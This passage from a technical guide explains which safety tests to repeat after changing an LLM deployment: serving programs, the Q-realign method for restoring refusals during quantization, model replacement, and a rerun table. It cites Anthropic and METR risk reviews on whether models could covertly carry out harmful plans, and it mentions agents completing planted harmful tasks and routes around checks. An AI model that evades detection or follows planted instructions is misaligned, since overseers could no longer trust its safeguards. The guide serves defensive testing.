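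Replacing the serving program can matter more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models in five serving programs and a reference program, all with 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, one request at a time and the same chat template. Most scores differed by only a few points, but one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.9% in another. The model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between programs. The researchers traced the differences to caching, low-level code for graphics processors, and default settings that alter the logits.

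An operator can correct a default setting but may have to accept the numerical differences, so a comparison should begin by listing each program's defaults. Some programs also require the weights in another format. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) counts that conversion as part of the effect of choosing such a program, which is appropriate for someone deciding whether to switch. To find the cause of a shift, however, a tester would have to run the original and converted weights in the same program, if one supports both.

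### Restoring refusals during quantization

If a build fails the test, its maker can try another format, use more bits, or repair the refusals. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) combines that repair with quantization for models that have lost refusals through fine-tuning.

They first train a linear classifier on each block of the original, safe model to separate the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. They then choose the quantization settings for the fine-tuned model with two aims. For harmless prompts, each block's output should stay close to what it was before quantization. For harmful prompts, the activations should move firmly to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model would have refused. With y = 1 for a harmful prompt and y = 0 for a harmless one, the method minimizes

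$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh - \hat W\hat h\rVert^2 + y\,\lambda \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(w\cdot\hat h + b)}\right)$$

Here h is the activation entering the block, W is the block's weights, and hats mark quantized values. The parameters w and b define the classifier's boundary, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data with 0% to 20% harmful examples. On average, the fine-tuned models gave harmful replies to 37.3% of harmful requests, and the repair reduced this to 7.6%. Accuracy on a general test fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. The repair takes under 40 minutes on one graphics card for a model of this size. However, these results are for 8-bit quantization, which alters a model less than 4-bit quantization does. With the most harmful data, the repaired model still gave harmful replies 11.0% of the time.

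A repaired build is a new build, so it needs the same tests, including harmless requests and prefills. The repair could also disrupt an activation probe the host uses as a classifier. Ordinary quantization did little damage to probes in the study of model updates described earlier, but this repair method deliberately shifts the activations of harmful prompts. The host should recheck the probe's detection rate and threshold before relying on it.

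### Replacing the model

A new model can break assumptions in every other layer, even if the operator keeps the same template, system prompt and classifiers. It may rank instructions differently, represent harm differently in its activations, or not have been trained on the schema's refusal option. It may also be more capable, which can invalidate a safety argument that relies partly on the old model's limitations.

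Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

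In contract terms, Anthropic's first claim is an assumption that the model cannot carry out certain harmful plans undetected. A stronger model can make that assumption false even if every safeguard works as before. The developer therefore has to measure the relevant capabilities of each new model and decide in advance which results would invalidate the safety argument.

The measured margin can also shrink before anyone is sure that it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined a different danger, that models speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

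The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale when a company switches to a better model. A classifier that was nearly as capable as the old model may be much weaker than the new one. An agent that used to fail at long tasks may now complete them, including harmful ones that someone planted in its data. The company needs to repeat the tests that the old model passed because it was incompetent.

Customers of a hosted model may not know when it changes. They can run a small fixed set of harmful and harmless requests every week and compare the results with stored ones. If the results shift by more than the normal variation, they can start the full procedure.

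### What to rerun after each change

Checks that do not involve the model need less retesting. If the payment service enforces the refund limit, a new quantization format cannot affect that limit, so the operator needs to retest it only when the payment service, its permissions or the routes to it change.

| Change | Assumptions it can break | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, or a different build at the same number of bits | The refusal rate measured on the original still holds; probe scores keep their meaning | Paired test with a control, with and without prefill; harmless requests; probe detection and false alarms |
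| Fine-tuning | Trained refusals and instruction priority survive | The same tests, plus system prompt rules, for several training seeds if possible |
| Chat template | Role markers match those used in training | Comparison of the resulting tokens; refusals; conflicts between system prompt and user |
| System prompt | New text does not weaken an old rule | Each rule under pressure from users and from planted instructions |
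| Sampling settings, or access to prefill | Callers stay within the tested range | Repeated draws across the whole permitted range; prefilled replies if callers can use them |
| Output schema or grammar | The model can still refuse, and the application recognizes a refusal | Harmful requests under the new format; handling of refusals and retries |
| KV cache compression | The model can still attend to every rule in the prompt | Secrecy and other prompt rules at the exact compression level in use |
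| Skipping of model blocks | The model processes harmful requests as it did in testing | Paired refusal test; harmless requests; length and cost of replies |
| Serving program, hardware or batch settings | Defaults and rounding do not shift replies near the boundary | Comparison of default settings; paired test on the exact stack in use |
| Classifier or threshold | Detection and false-alarm rates still hold; the layers do not miss the same requests | Both rates at the new threshold; conditional miss rates; whether the software stops a reply in time |
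| Tools, permissions or data sources | No new combination of permissions is unsafe; every action passes a check | Calls that must fail; planted instructions; routes around the check |
| Replacement of the model | All of the assumptions above that concern the model, and any argument from limited capability | Every test that involves the model; capability tests; fresh attacks on the complete stack |
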